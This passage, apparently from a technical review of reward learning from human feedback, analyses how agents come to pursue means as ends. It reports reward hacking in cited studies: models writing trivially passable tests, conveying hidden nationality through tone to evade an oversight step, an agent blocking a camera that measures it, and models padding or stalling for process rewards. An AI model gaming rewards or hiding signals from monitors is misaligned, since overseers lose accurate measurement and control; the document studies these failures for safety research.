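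The judge could correct this fault if she knew what the agent was doing. The value in Theorem 3 assumes that the agent will act optimally from the clip's last state onwards. Someone who has watched the band rehearse for a month no longer expects a concert tomorrow, and if she judged the clips by what this band will actually do next, she would no longer favour rehearsal. Continuing feedback therefore helps against conflation to the extent that it changes the judge's expectations, and short clips picked at random do that poorly.

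### People who hand out the reward themselves

The same problem can arise when researchers let a person reward the agent directly, by pressing a button for praise or blame as it acts, even though no model of choice is used to infer the reward. According to Marklund and colleagues, Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people often use such feedback to say how good an action is compared with the best one available. An agent that takes this feedback as reward can then have an incentive to remain in states that are worth nothing.

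People tend to give more praise than blame, so an agent can gain reward overall by stepping back and then forward again, as in the bicycle example, even if the trainer judged every step correctly. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who developed the TAMER system for training agents from human feedback, named these loops *positive circuits*.

A trainer could rule out such circuits by giving the best action a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward, but choices between clips don't determine where zero lies. Knox and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises the partial return of two equally long clips equally, so it changes no choice. It can still reverse the task. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal will hurry there, but if the reward for every step rises by 2, the agent earns 1 point for each step it stays away.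 In small grid worlds that end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that learning from partial return did catastrophically badly unless they applied a makeshift correction for this problem.

So an agent trained on human choices may linger short of the goal even if people judged the clips exactly as the program assumes. The agent's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that people's expectations are the cause.

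### How well partial return describes real choices

To test the assumption directly, researchers need a task whose true reward they know. Knox and colleagues, who also did the driving audit, built one in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and every move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road. A coin adds a dollar and a roadblock subtracts one. They taught these rules to people recruited online, let them drive the van, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

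They compared partial return with *regret*, their measure of how far a route falls short of the best possible driving. In this task, regret depends on the reward along the route and on the values of its start and end positions. If two routes have the same start, regret and bootstrapped return rank them the same way.

| Assumption about choices | Prediction error | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
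|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice, and the last column converts it back to a probability. Partial return beats a coin toss by less than one might expect, given how much work depends on that assumption. Regret does better, but not by a lot. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because people could answer that two routes were equally good, and no model of this kind can predict that answer with a smaller error than a coin toss.

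A second test separates foresight from reward more cleanly. Knox and colleagues compared pairs of routes that had the same difference in partial return. People still tended to favour the route on which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is the most direct evidence that people reward promising positions when they compare clips. However, everyone in this toy task had just learned the rules, so their expectations were probably more accurate than those of a contractor judging a 1.7-second clip of Pong.

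Knox and colleagues trained agents to drive the van using rewards learned from the human choices. With about 180 choices or more, even the reward based on partial return always led to nearly the best possible driving. With fewer choices, the reward based on regret succeeded more often. But the researchers had collected part of the data solely to help partial return, and without that part, the partial-return reward produced driving worse than random moves. So the wrong assumption did little harm once they had chosen comparisons to suit it. Teams that do not know the true reward would find it harder to tell whether their comparisons suit the assumption.

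### Asking people to judge differently

If people do not choose as the program assumes, one could try to change the people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery van. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for methods like these.) They used three kinds of help:

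- They displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it, to 39 and 43 people respectively, with 42 others as a control group. Both groups moved clearly towards the measure they saw. This would not work in practice, because nobody can display a reward that they are still trying to learn.
- They taught groups of ten people to calculate one measure or the other. Both groups again moved clearly. When people trained on the van judged a different game, with a spaceship, the training in partial return carried over and the training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired them out.
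- They changed only the question, in groups of nine. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

In the spaceship game, the regret model fitted the choices of the control group, who had received no special training, better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained in partial return. People seem to look ahead by default, and training only partly suppresses this.

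Getting people to choose by partial return did not reliably improve the learned reward either. After the training with the van, people's choices followed partial return more closely, but the rewards learned from them led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weaknesses of partial return itself. Influencing people to choose by partial return did improve the result in the spaceship game, and also when the researchers changed only the question.

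When people judge clips with foresight, their choices also contain information that partial return leaves out. Ibarz and colleagues found that in games with rare points, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, their synthetic judge marked many pairs as equal because neither clip contained a point. A person who judged strictly by partial return would do the same, and in Van Roy's grid she would have no preference between any two clips that stopped short of the treasure.

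## Can a system learn what people want apart from how they expect to get it?

Foresight makes people's choices more informative, but the standard method records it as reward. A designer can change the program rather than train people to choose without foresight. She can have the program interpret choices as judgements of actions, stop the agent from adding up its rewards over time, or estimate people's expectations separately from their goals.

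### Comparing each action with the best one

The *advantage* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, minus the total it could expect from taking the best action instead. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Regret, the measure that fitted the delivery-van choices best, is the sum of the advantages of the actions in a clip, with the sign reversed.

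*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return. The program fits a number to each step so that the sum over a clip explains people's choices. The advantage meets this requirement, so the program learns the advantage and uses it as the reward.

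If the system learns the advantage exactly, treating it as the reward does no harm. No action gets a reward above 0, so the best possible total is 0, and the agent reaches it only by taking a best action at every step. The policies that maximise this reward are therefore the ones that are best under the true reward, however much the agent discounts the future.

In the band's world, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, looking for bookings, moving on from rehearsal and giving the concert all have an advantage of 0. Staying in the common state has an advantage of −1.12 and staying at the instrumental goal has one of −2.12. A reward equal to value pays 16.8 for every extra day of rehearsal, while a reward equal to advantage takes away 2.12. Marklund and colleagues point out this contrast themselves. (Advantage amounts to the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with value as the potential, so its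 safety should not be a surprise.)

Foresight can produce a harmless reward here and a ruinous one in Theorem 2 because the reward models take different inputs. If two one-step clips start in the same state, their end states differ in value by the same amount as their actions differ in advantage. A reward model that takes only the end state as input can fit the choice between the clips only by learning value, while one that also takes the starting state and the action can fit it by learning advantage.

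When clips start in different states, the learned reward depends on how people judge them. Someone who judges by regret subtracts the prospects the agent started with, while someone who judges by bootstrapped return gives a clip credit for starting in a good position. From the second person's choices, even a model given both states and actions would learn a reward of about 15.8 for each extra day of rehearsal, against an average of 3.2 for going round the circuit, and the band would rehearse forever. People in the delivery-van study favoured routes on which the van's prospects improved more. That fits regret, but such routes also tend to end in better positions, which someone judging by bootstrapped return would favour too.

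### When the estimate is slightly wrong

No program learns the advantage exactly. An agent can use an estimate of it by taking the action with the highest estimate in each state, or by treating the estimates as rewards and looking for the policy with the highest total. The two methods would agree if the estimates were exact, but errors in the estimates can add up under the second method.

For example, small errors can make a step forward and a step back add up to a positive reward, creating a loop like the bicycle's. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent will always end the run, even in a task where it should keep going.

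Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 grids of three to ten squares, with simulated judges who chose by regret. They varied the number of choices (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the judges made random errors, which gave 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better. In the other two, both methods performed close to the best possible.

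So positive loops do reappear, but they seldom changed the result in these grids. When the researchers shifted the estimates so that the best action in every state was estimated at exactly 0, the difference disappeared in all 90 grids. They advise against this correction in practice, because it could change the task if people were actually choosing by partial return. They prefer to include clips that continue after the end of a run, with every extra step worth 0, which gives the program a fixed zero to measure other rewards against. In 30 larger grids, these clips brought the best estimate in each state closer to 0, and agents that used the estimates as reward did poorly without them.

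Marklund and colleagues cite this work as showing that an agent does poorly when its reward only approximates advantage. But Knox and colleagues call the mistake "not ruinous" when averaged over many runs, and they found that agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. They could not explain, however, what determines whether a learned reward contains a positive loop, so they warn designers not to assume it has none.

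### Why training on single replies may work

The same paper offers an unusual reading of how companies trained chat models such as ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2. People compare replies instead of clips, and the language model learns to produce replies that the fitted reward model scores highly. A conversation has many turns, but the training treats each reply as a complete task and ignores whatever happens afterwards. In effect, the discount factor is 0. (The model writes its reply one token at a time, but Knox and colleagues count the whole reply as one action.)

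This is hard to justify if the score is a reward in the usual sense. Rewards should add up over a conversation, and changing the discount factor usually changes which policy is best. Comparisons of single replies provide no information about the right discount factor, since each reply has only one reward.

The problem goes away if people choose by regret, because the score then estimates the reply's advantage, which already includes whatever the person expects the reply to lead to. So choosing the reply with the highest score is correct for any discount factor, with no change to the code.

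This argument shows that the method would make sense if raters chose by regret, but not that they do. It also doesn't justify adding up the same reward model's scores over a long conversation, because the total would depend on the arbitrary zero point and on every loop the errors had created.

### An agent that looks one step ahead

An agent whose reward is pure value is also protected if it ignores the future. In the band's world, suppose the reward is 0 in the common state, 16.8 at the instrumental goal (rehearsal) and 18.9 at the terminal goal (the concert). An agent that considers only the next state's reward leaves rehearsal for the concert, because 18.9 is more than 16.8. In the common state it looks for a booking, because a small chance of 16.8 is better than nothing. Both choices are optimal, and the same holds in any world where the true reward depends only on the state, because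 the best action is then always one that leads to the highest expected value.

Even a little concern for the future spoils this. With a discount factor γ, the agent prefers to keep rehearsing if

16.76/(1 − γ) > 18.88 + [γ²ε/(1 − γ(1 − ε))] × 16.76/(1 − γ)

The left side is the discounted total reward from rehearsing forever, and the right side is the total from giving one concert, waiting for the next booking and then rehearsing forever. With ε = 1/15, the two are equal at γ ≈ 0.113. Above that, rehearsing forever earns more, so even an agent that values tomorrow's reward at 12 per cent of today's will keep rehearsing instead of giving the concert. The Atari agents in the last section valued the next step's reward at 99 per cent.

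An agent that plans exactly two days ahead, without discounting, also gets trapped, much as people do when they procrastinate. If the band rehearses tomorrow and performs the day after, it earns 16.8 + 18.9, or about 35.6. If it performs tomorrow, it earns only 18.9, because the next day it is looking for bookings again. So the agent puts the concert off by a day, and the next day it makes the same plan.

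A short-sighted agent needs some value in its reward, though. Under the true reward it would never leave the common state, since the next state on the route costs 1. Calculating the behaviour for different degrees of conflation gives this comparison:

| Degree β | Agent that looks one step ahead | Agent that maximises its long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never takes a booking | gives concerts |
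| 0.05 | never takes a booking | gives concerts |
| 0.10 | gives concerts | gives concerts |
| 0.15 | gives concerts | rehearses forever |
| 1 | gives concerts | rehearses forever |

Whether a given degree of conflation is safe therefore depends on how far ahead the agent plans. TAMER, the system in which a person praises or blames an agent as it acts, takes the short-sighted approach. The agent predicts how the trainer would respond to each available action and chooses the one with the best predicted response. Praise for going round in a circle does no harm if the agent never adds up the praise it expects from future actions.

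### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind for language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick now that will pay off at a later step.

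The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that was scored on those tests. It also earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but not for how thorough they were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

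In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way conveyed nationality through the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

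The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, where the agent was meant to push only one into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole for reward. The one-step agent pushed in one box and stopped.

All three failures involve bad measurement or tampering with measurement, so they are only indirect evidence about means treated as ends. The grid comes closest to the three-state model. For approval, Farquhar and colleagues added the value function of a well-behaved policy to the environment's reward, mixing reward with value. The one-step agent completed the task with this mixture, more reliably when the value function was less noisy. The agents with longer horizons failed, but they did so by blocking the camera. The paper doesn't report any agent that lingered at a promising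 position.

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried estimating approval in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring the result. The agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy, so the hidden signal returned. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out.

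This makes the agent depend on the overseer's judgement. In the band's world, an overseer who overrated another day of rehearsal by more than 2.12 would keep a one-step agent rehearsing forever, and the agent could not learn from experience that concerts bring more reward. The agent also misses good plans that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so MONA would probably never have taught it. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

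### Learning goals and expectations together

The remaining approach lets the agent plan as far ahead as it likes and tries to give it the right reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, introduced the bootstrapped return for this purpose. Their program assumes that people judge clips by it, and fits both functions at once, the reward r and the value V:

probability of choosing A = σ([r before the last state of A + V at the last state of A] − [the same sum for B])

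The agent then receives r alone as its reward. V describes what the person expects, and she may be wrong.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. She compares two clips. In the first, the robot takes one step to the left, and in the second, it takes two steps along the ordinary route. She prefers the second clip if she thinks the left side is a dead end. But if she believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she prefers the first because it looks like a shortcut.

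If the grid does not wrap around, a program that interprets her choices as advantages infers the wrong reward. The program uses the grid's true layout and models her as knowing it too, so it can explain her preference only by attaching reward to something about moving left. An agent trained on this reward pushes against the left wall. The bootstrapped model can give the left edge a high value but no reward, so an agent trained on its reward goes to the treasure.

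The data can separate reward from value because a state counts towards reward in the middle of a clip and towards value at the end. For example, someone might compare two clips of the band. In the first, it rehearses for two days and then gives a concert. In the second, it looks for a booking, rehearses for a day and then gives the same concert. The values cancel because both clips end at that concert. Only the negative reward for the extra day of rehearsal remains, and the model predicts that she picks the first clip 27 per cent of the time. From this the program can learn that rehearsal has negative reward, however highly she values a band that is about to perform.

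### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a system can in principle learn what a person wants apart from how she expects to get it, given two axioms about her preferences between clips and between endless futures, which may involve chance.

1. Some reward function expresses her preferences between endless futures. She prefers the future with the higher average reward, and if the averages are equal, the one that gains more along the way.
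2. She has some idea of how the agent will act and how the world will respond. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the endless future that starts with that clip and continues as she imagines.

Her idea of the future can be completely wrong, as long as the long-run average she expects doesn't depend on the starting point.

The theorem has two parts. First, some pair of functions r and V explains all her preferences between clips. Second, in every pair that explains them, r ranks endless futures as she does. The second part matters more, because it rules out a wrong r that fits her choices when paired with a suitable V.

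The proof shows why wrong beliefs do no damage. One pair that always fits is her true reward minus the long-run average reward she expects, together with the value that follows from her beliefs. Her beliefs also affect the number subtracted from the reward, but that number is the same in every state, so it doesn't change which future is best.

Someone who ignores the future altogether breaks the second axiom. Marklund and Van Roy handle this case by adding to the model an imaginary state in which nothing further happens. They also make two assumptions that are harder to meet. The person's reward must depend on states that appear in the clip, and the program must see enough choices to know her preference between any two clips. With the logistic formula, short clips can be enough.

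### What the simulation showed

To test the method with limited data, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew that the grid had walls. The other thought it wrapped around and so placed a high value on every corner. Each compared pairs of short random walks, and the method recovered the same reward function from both sets of comparisons.

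It needed roughly 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. The contractors who judged Atari clips would have needed about twenty hours to make that many choices, and this grid has only 25 squares. Marklund and Van Roy had made the test harder by removing pairs of clips that ended in the same state. When they multiplied the values by 2, 4 or 8, learning was much slower because differences in value outweighed differences in reward. Comparing only clips that ended in the same state sped learning up again.

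They also worked out when each way of fitting the choices would recover a reward that matches the person's goals, given unlimited data and an agent that knows how its environment works:

| People choose by | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as advantage | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Advantage | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct |
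| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row. It works for people who judge by partial return because it can set all the values to zero. It still fails for people who judge by advantage and are mistaken about the world. Regret was the measure with the best support in the delivery-van study, so if the participants were wrong about how the van moved, none of the three methods would be sure to recover their goals.

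### How exact the separation has to be

Marklund and colleagues later wrote that perfect disentanglement "may be too difficult", and that even a little remaining entanglement could cause severe misalignment. The three-state model gives a rough idea of how little would be safe. Suppose the program learns the reward correctly except at the instrumental goal, where the reward it learns is too high. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the agent is trapped if the error exceeds 2.25. The true rewards run from −1 to 20, so on a scale from 0 to 1 this error is 0.107, about the size that remained after 15,000 choices in the grid. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, an error of 0.002 on the same scale is enough to trap the agent.

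The comparison is rough, since the grid's error is an average over all its squares and an error elsewhere might do no harm, but the trouble has the same source in both cases. Conflation is most dangerous where the instrumental goal has an enormous value and a small downside, because the value dominates people's choices and makes the downside hard to see. Separating the two would take the most data in such a world. Pairs of clips that end in the same state would help a lot, if the designer could find them.

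### People and language models

Marklund and Van Roy simulated all their choices using their own formula. No one seems to have published a test in which the method learned both functions from human choices or trained a language model. An obvious first test would use the 1,812 choices from the delivery-van study, because the true reward there is known.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested a related assumption, that people's choices depend on what they expect the agent to do. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one showing a faster drive and the other a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Those who had seen it crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen it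 drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that had watched nothing did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis covered 138 people and used only answers they were extremely sure of.

This supports the idea that a judge who knew the band never performed would stop favouring rehearsal. Dandekar and colleagues therefore suggest periodically showing people the agent's current behaviour during training. In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, correct beliefs about the agent usually helped. With its randomness set to 0.5, an agent that sometimes acted at random scored −7.4 if the judge knew about the randomness and −8.5 if the judge thought it made no mistakes. At a setting of 0.1, however, the agent did better with the judge who thought it made no mistakes.

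*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes a more general approach to judges who may be wrong about what an AI is doing. It assumes that the program already knows everything about how a person judges except what she values. Even then, some ambiguity about her values generally remains, and the paper works out when it disappears.

Language models pose a problem that more of the usual data would not solve. In a conversation, the state is the whole transcript so far. When people compare single replies, each clip consists of a prompt, a reply and the resulting transcript. The bootstrapped model scores the clip as the reward for giving that reply to that prompt, plus the value of that transcript. Both terms depend on the same prompt and reply, so the program can move any amount from one to the other without changing any prediction. To separate them, people would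 have to judge stretches of conversation that start and end at different points, and two different conversations never end in the same transcript.

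## Do rewards for reasoning steps and tool use stop language models short of the answer?

A language model usually writes at length before it answers a mathematics problem, and one that uses tools may make dozens of calls before it finishes a task. Engineers can train it with an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result and might be 1 point if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. They can also add a *process reward* for each intermediate step, such as writing a line of algebra or opening a file. A second model, the *process reward model*, usually scores the steps.

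As in chess, a single reward at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Process rewards address this by rewarding individual steps. But those steps are a means to the answer, so a model could learn to keep taking steps instead of answering.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A high score for a step can mean that the step is correct, or that the model is now likely to reach the right answer. The best-known scores for correctness come from PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged individual lines of solutions. It took 800,000 judgements to cover about 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). A program can estimate the likelihood of reaching the right answer by having the model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often it succeeds. This needs no human judges but takes a lot of computing (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025, *Stop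 Summation*).

The two scores can differ. The step "Let x be the number of apples" is correct but may not bring the model closer to the answer. A step with a small error may do little harm if the model checks its work later.

If a right answer earns 1, anything else earns 0 and future rewards aren't discounted, then the value of a partial solution is the chance that it leads to a right answer. A reward equal to this chance therefore uses value as reward. (This is the value under the current model, whereas Marklund and colleagues use the value under the best policy.) Rewarding a step for being correct conflates means with ends only in the informal sense, because it rewards a means without measuring its value.

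Suppose a model starts with a 0.5 chance of solving a problem, and three good steps raise the chance to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the reward for each step equals the chance of success after it, the model gets 2.3 points in total for these steps. If it then restates its last line ten times, the chance stays at 0.9 and it gets another 9 points.

A reward for the *change* in the chance pays 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 for the three steps and nothing for the restatements. If the chance counts as 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong or missing one, the changes add up to 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 otherwise, however many steps the model takes. Potential-based shaping uses the same arithmetic. The change is also the step's advantage over what the model would ordinarily have done next, not over the best possible step.

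### A tenth of a point per step

Both conditions that Marklund and colleagues describe seem to hold when a model's reward is the sum of its step scores. The model can answer a problem only once, so it cannot visit the high-reward state often. It can also keep writing promising steps, which have no true reward of their own, until it reaches a length limit. A model that never answers gets a true reward of zero, the lowest possible in this setting.

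Suppose a problem takes six steps and the limit is forty. Each acceptable step earns 0.1 and a right answer earns 1.

| Response | Reward for steps | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, then the right answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Forty steps, no answer | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Thirty-nine steps, then the right answer | 3.9 | 1 | 4.9 |

Seventeen steps without an answer are enough to earn more than a quick solution, but a model scores highest if it pads its work and then answers at the last moment. We should therefore expect padding from the reward alone, and some other factor is needed to explain why a model would not answer at all.

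One possibility is that the model can't detect how much space it has left. Suppose each further step has a 5 per cent chance of using up the remaining space. Writing another step before answering gains 0.1 points but risks the 1 point for the answer, an average loss of 0.05. Continuing therefore gives the higher expected reward, and the same is true at every later step, so the model continues until it runs out of space. By then it has collected about 2 points on average, compared with 1 for answering at once. If the chance were above 10 per cent, answering at once would be better.

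The other possibility is that a model loses points by trying to answer, because a wrong line in the solution gets a low score. A model that only discusses the problem makes no such mistakes.

### Thinking without solving

Cheng and colleagues found a clear case of this. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, on about 8,000 competition problems. With the usual method, which credits each step with its own score plus all later scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version collapsed at the 25th update. The model had learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it. By the 80th update, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent.

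They show how this happens with one attempt from training. The task was to rotate a complex number by 45 degrees around another one. The model wrote three steps of general thinking and six steps of solution, several of them wrong:

| Step | Part of the response | Score | Credit when scores are added | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
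| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. When the scores are added, training encourages the thinking and discourages every step of the solution, including the two that scored well. The whole attempt earned 2.54 points, but it would have earned 2.71 if the model had stopped after the third step.

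An outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version that received 1 point for a right answer on a tenth of the problems, and with added scores it collapsed at the 25th update too. Even on those problems, two thinking steps like the ones in the table earn more than a right answer.

This is probably the closest match to the soccer players who stayed beside the ball. Thinking about a problem is a means to solving it, and the model could keep doing it for about 0.9 points a step. However, the process reward model scored each step for correctness, not for how likely it was to lead to a solution. General remarks earned too much reward because they contain little that can be wrong.

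### Scoring a response by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. Under their method, called PURE, the lowest step score decides what a response is worth. Every step up to the worst one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice they use a smoother version, in which each score r has a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). When the number T is small, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. (The table uses T = 1, and the training used T = 0.1.)

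Using the minimum removes the reward for adding steps. Thirty good steps have the same minimum as three, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In the rotation problem, every step now gets negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most. Training with this rule stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

But a model can also keep its minimum score high by leaving out the difficult part. The three thinking steps on their own have a minimum of 0.75, while the full attempt has a minimum of −0.70. A model that receives only step scores gets no points for the answer, so it never gains from an attempt that might contain an error.

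Around the 270th update, the model trained only on step scores developed an extreme version of this, replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or writing nothing. The process reward model gave such replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues explain that it processes text from beginning to end, so its score for a step can't take into account that nothing follows. They saw this in every experiment that used only process rewards, and they consider it unavoidable with reward models of this design. When they also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems, training remained stable.

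An empty reply such as "Thank you." stops as far short of the answer as possible, but it doesn't fit the three-state model. The language model has made no progress, so the reply's high score is a bad measurement.

### More steps, or only one

One could also average the step scores, so that a longer solution doesn't automatically earn more. Rahman and colleagues tried this with a process reward model that writes a short justification before it judges each step. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems. One of their formulas was

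reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the judge accepts the whole solution, otherwise 0)

The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at the 80th update and in 39 at the 270th, when it spread ordinary additions over several lines. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four compared.

Padding raises the reward only slightly, but training can magnify the gain. The first term is worth 0.379 if one step in 19 is wrong and 0.390 if one in 39 is wrong. The training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When the judge accepts all 16 or rejects all 16, the second term is the same for each, so the solutions differ only in their share of correct steps. The standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it makes a difference of 0.011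 count as much as a much larger difference would in a more varied group.

Another formula had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps, and subtracted 1/K for each wrong one. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1 point, while each step of a longer solution earns only a fraction. But those fractions add up to 1 when every step is correct, so the bias must come from the next part of the calculation, which subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.05, a correct one-step solution is left with 0.95 and a correct ten-step solution with 0.5.

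Cheng and colleagues found the same bias when they subtracted an average for each step, and their model also learned to write one enormous step. They removed the bias by calculating the average per token (a word or part of a word) and dividing by the maximum length instead of the number of steps.

Neither change in the number of steps kept the models from answering. The rewards encouraged them to lay out their solutions differently, and splitting an addition in two is hardly a means of reaching the answer. These experiments show how easily a model can exploit the rule for combining step scores, but they are weak evidence that it will stay at a promising stage instead of going on to the answer.

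### An editor that kept looking

Tool use gives a model more opportunities to delay its answer, because it can always look something up again. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, which involved choosing, ordering and trimming shots and adding sound and transitions. The model could inspect frames, analyse audio and run editing software for up to 100 turns, within limits on text length. If it delivered no valid file, the outcome reward was 0.

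For the process reward, a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged every turn. It gave +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or a real improvement to the edit; 0 for routine operations and honest status reports; and −1 for errors, false claims of having checked something and persistent repetition. A different model judged most of the finished work, so the agent could not improve both scores by learning what one model scores highly.

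Zhao and colleagues trained one version on the outcome alone, one with a process reward of fixed weight and one whose process reward faded to zero partway through. They tested each on 81 tasks from films that it had not seen, four times per task:

| Training | Average score | Score for sound and transitions | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
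| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Fading process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed process reward, the model kept gathering evidence and often did not commit to a result. After the 30th of 50 updates, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. Training raised the average number of turns it took to put a set of shuffled shots in order from 15 to 85. On the task of choosing shots, it scored 0.482, about the same as the 0.478 a program would get by selecting every available shot.

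Of the language-model experiments, this one most resembles the band that rehearses forever. Looking at footage is a means to a good edit, and an agent that has just looked closely at its material is in a good position to finish. It can keep inspecting shots but can hand in its work only once. The judge's rule against repetition applied only if the agent ran exactly the same shell command and got the same text back three turns in a row, so inspecting a slightly different frame each time would not break it.

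The agent still did better overall than before training, and it beat the agent trained on the outcome alone on sound and transitions. Zhao and colleagues suggest the overuse of good habits as one possible explanation. They trained each version only once, so the exact percentages could differ in another run.

### Why judging turns separately did not prevent it

This agent did not add up its process rewards over time. In the previous section, an agent that looked only one step ahead was safe even with a reward made entirely of value, so we might have expected this agent to be safe too.

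The training method compares eight runs of the same task. Each turn gets

credit = (outcome compared with the other runs) + λ × (process score compared with the other runs at the same turn)

where both comparisons are in standard deviations from the group's average, and λ, the weight of the process reward, is 0.5. The second term averages zero across the runs at each turn, so a run doesn't earn more merely by lasting longer.

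It can still discourage finishing. Suppose all eight runs reach turn 30. Seven of them inspect another shot and earn +1, while the eighth hands in its result with a short status report and earns 0. In the end, four runs, including the eighth, deliver work worth 0.6, and the other four deliver nothing. The good outcome gives the eighth run's last turn a credit of +0.94. Its process score is 2.47 standard deviations below the average, which contributes −1.24. The total is −0.30, so training makes the model less likely to hand in its work at that point, even though the work was as good as any in the group.

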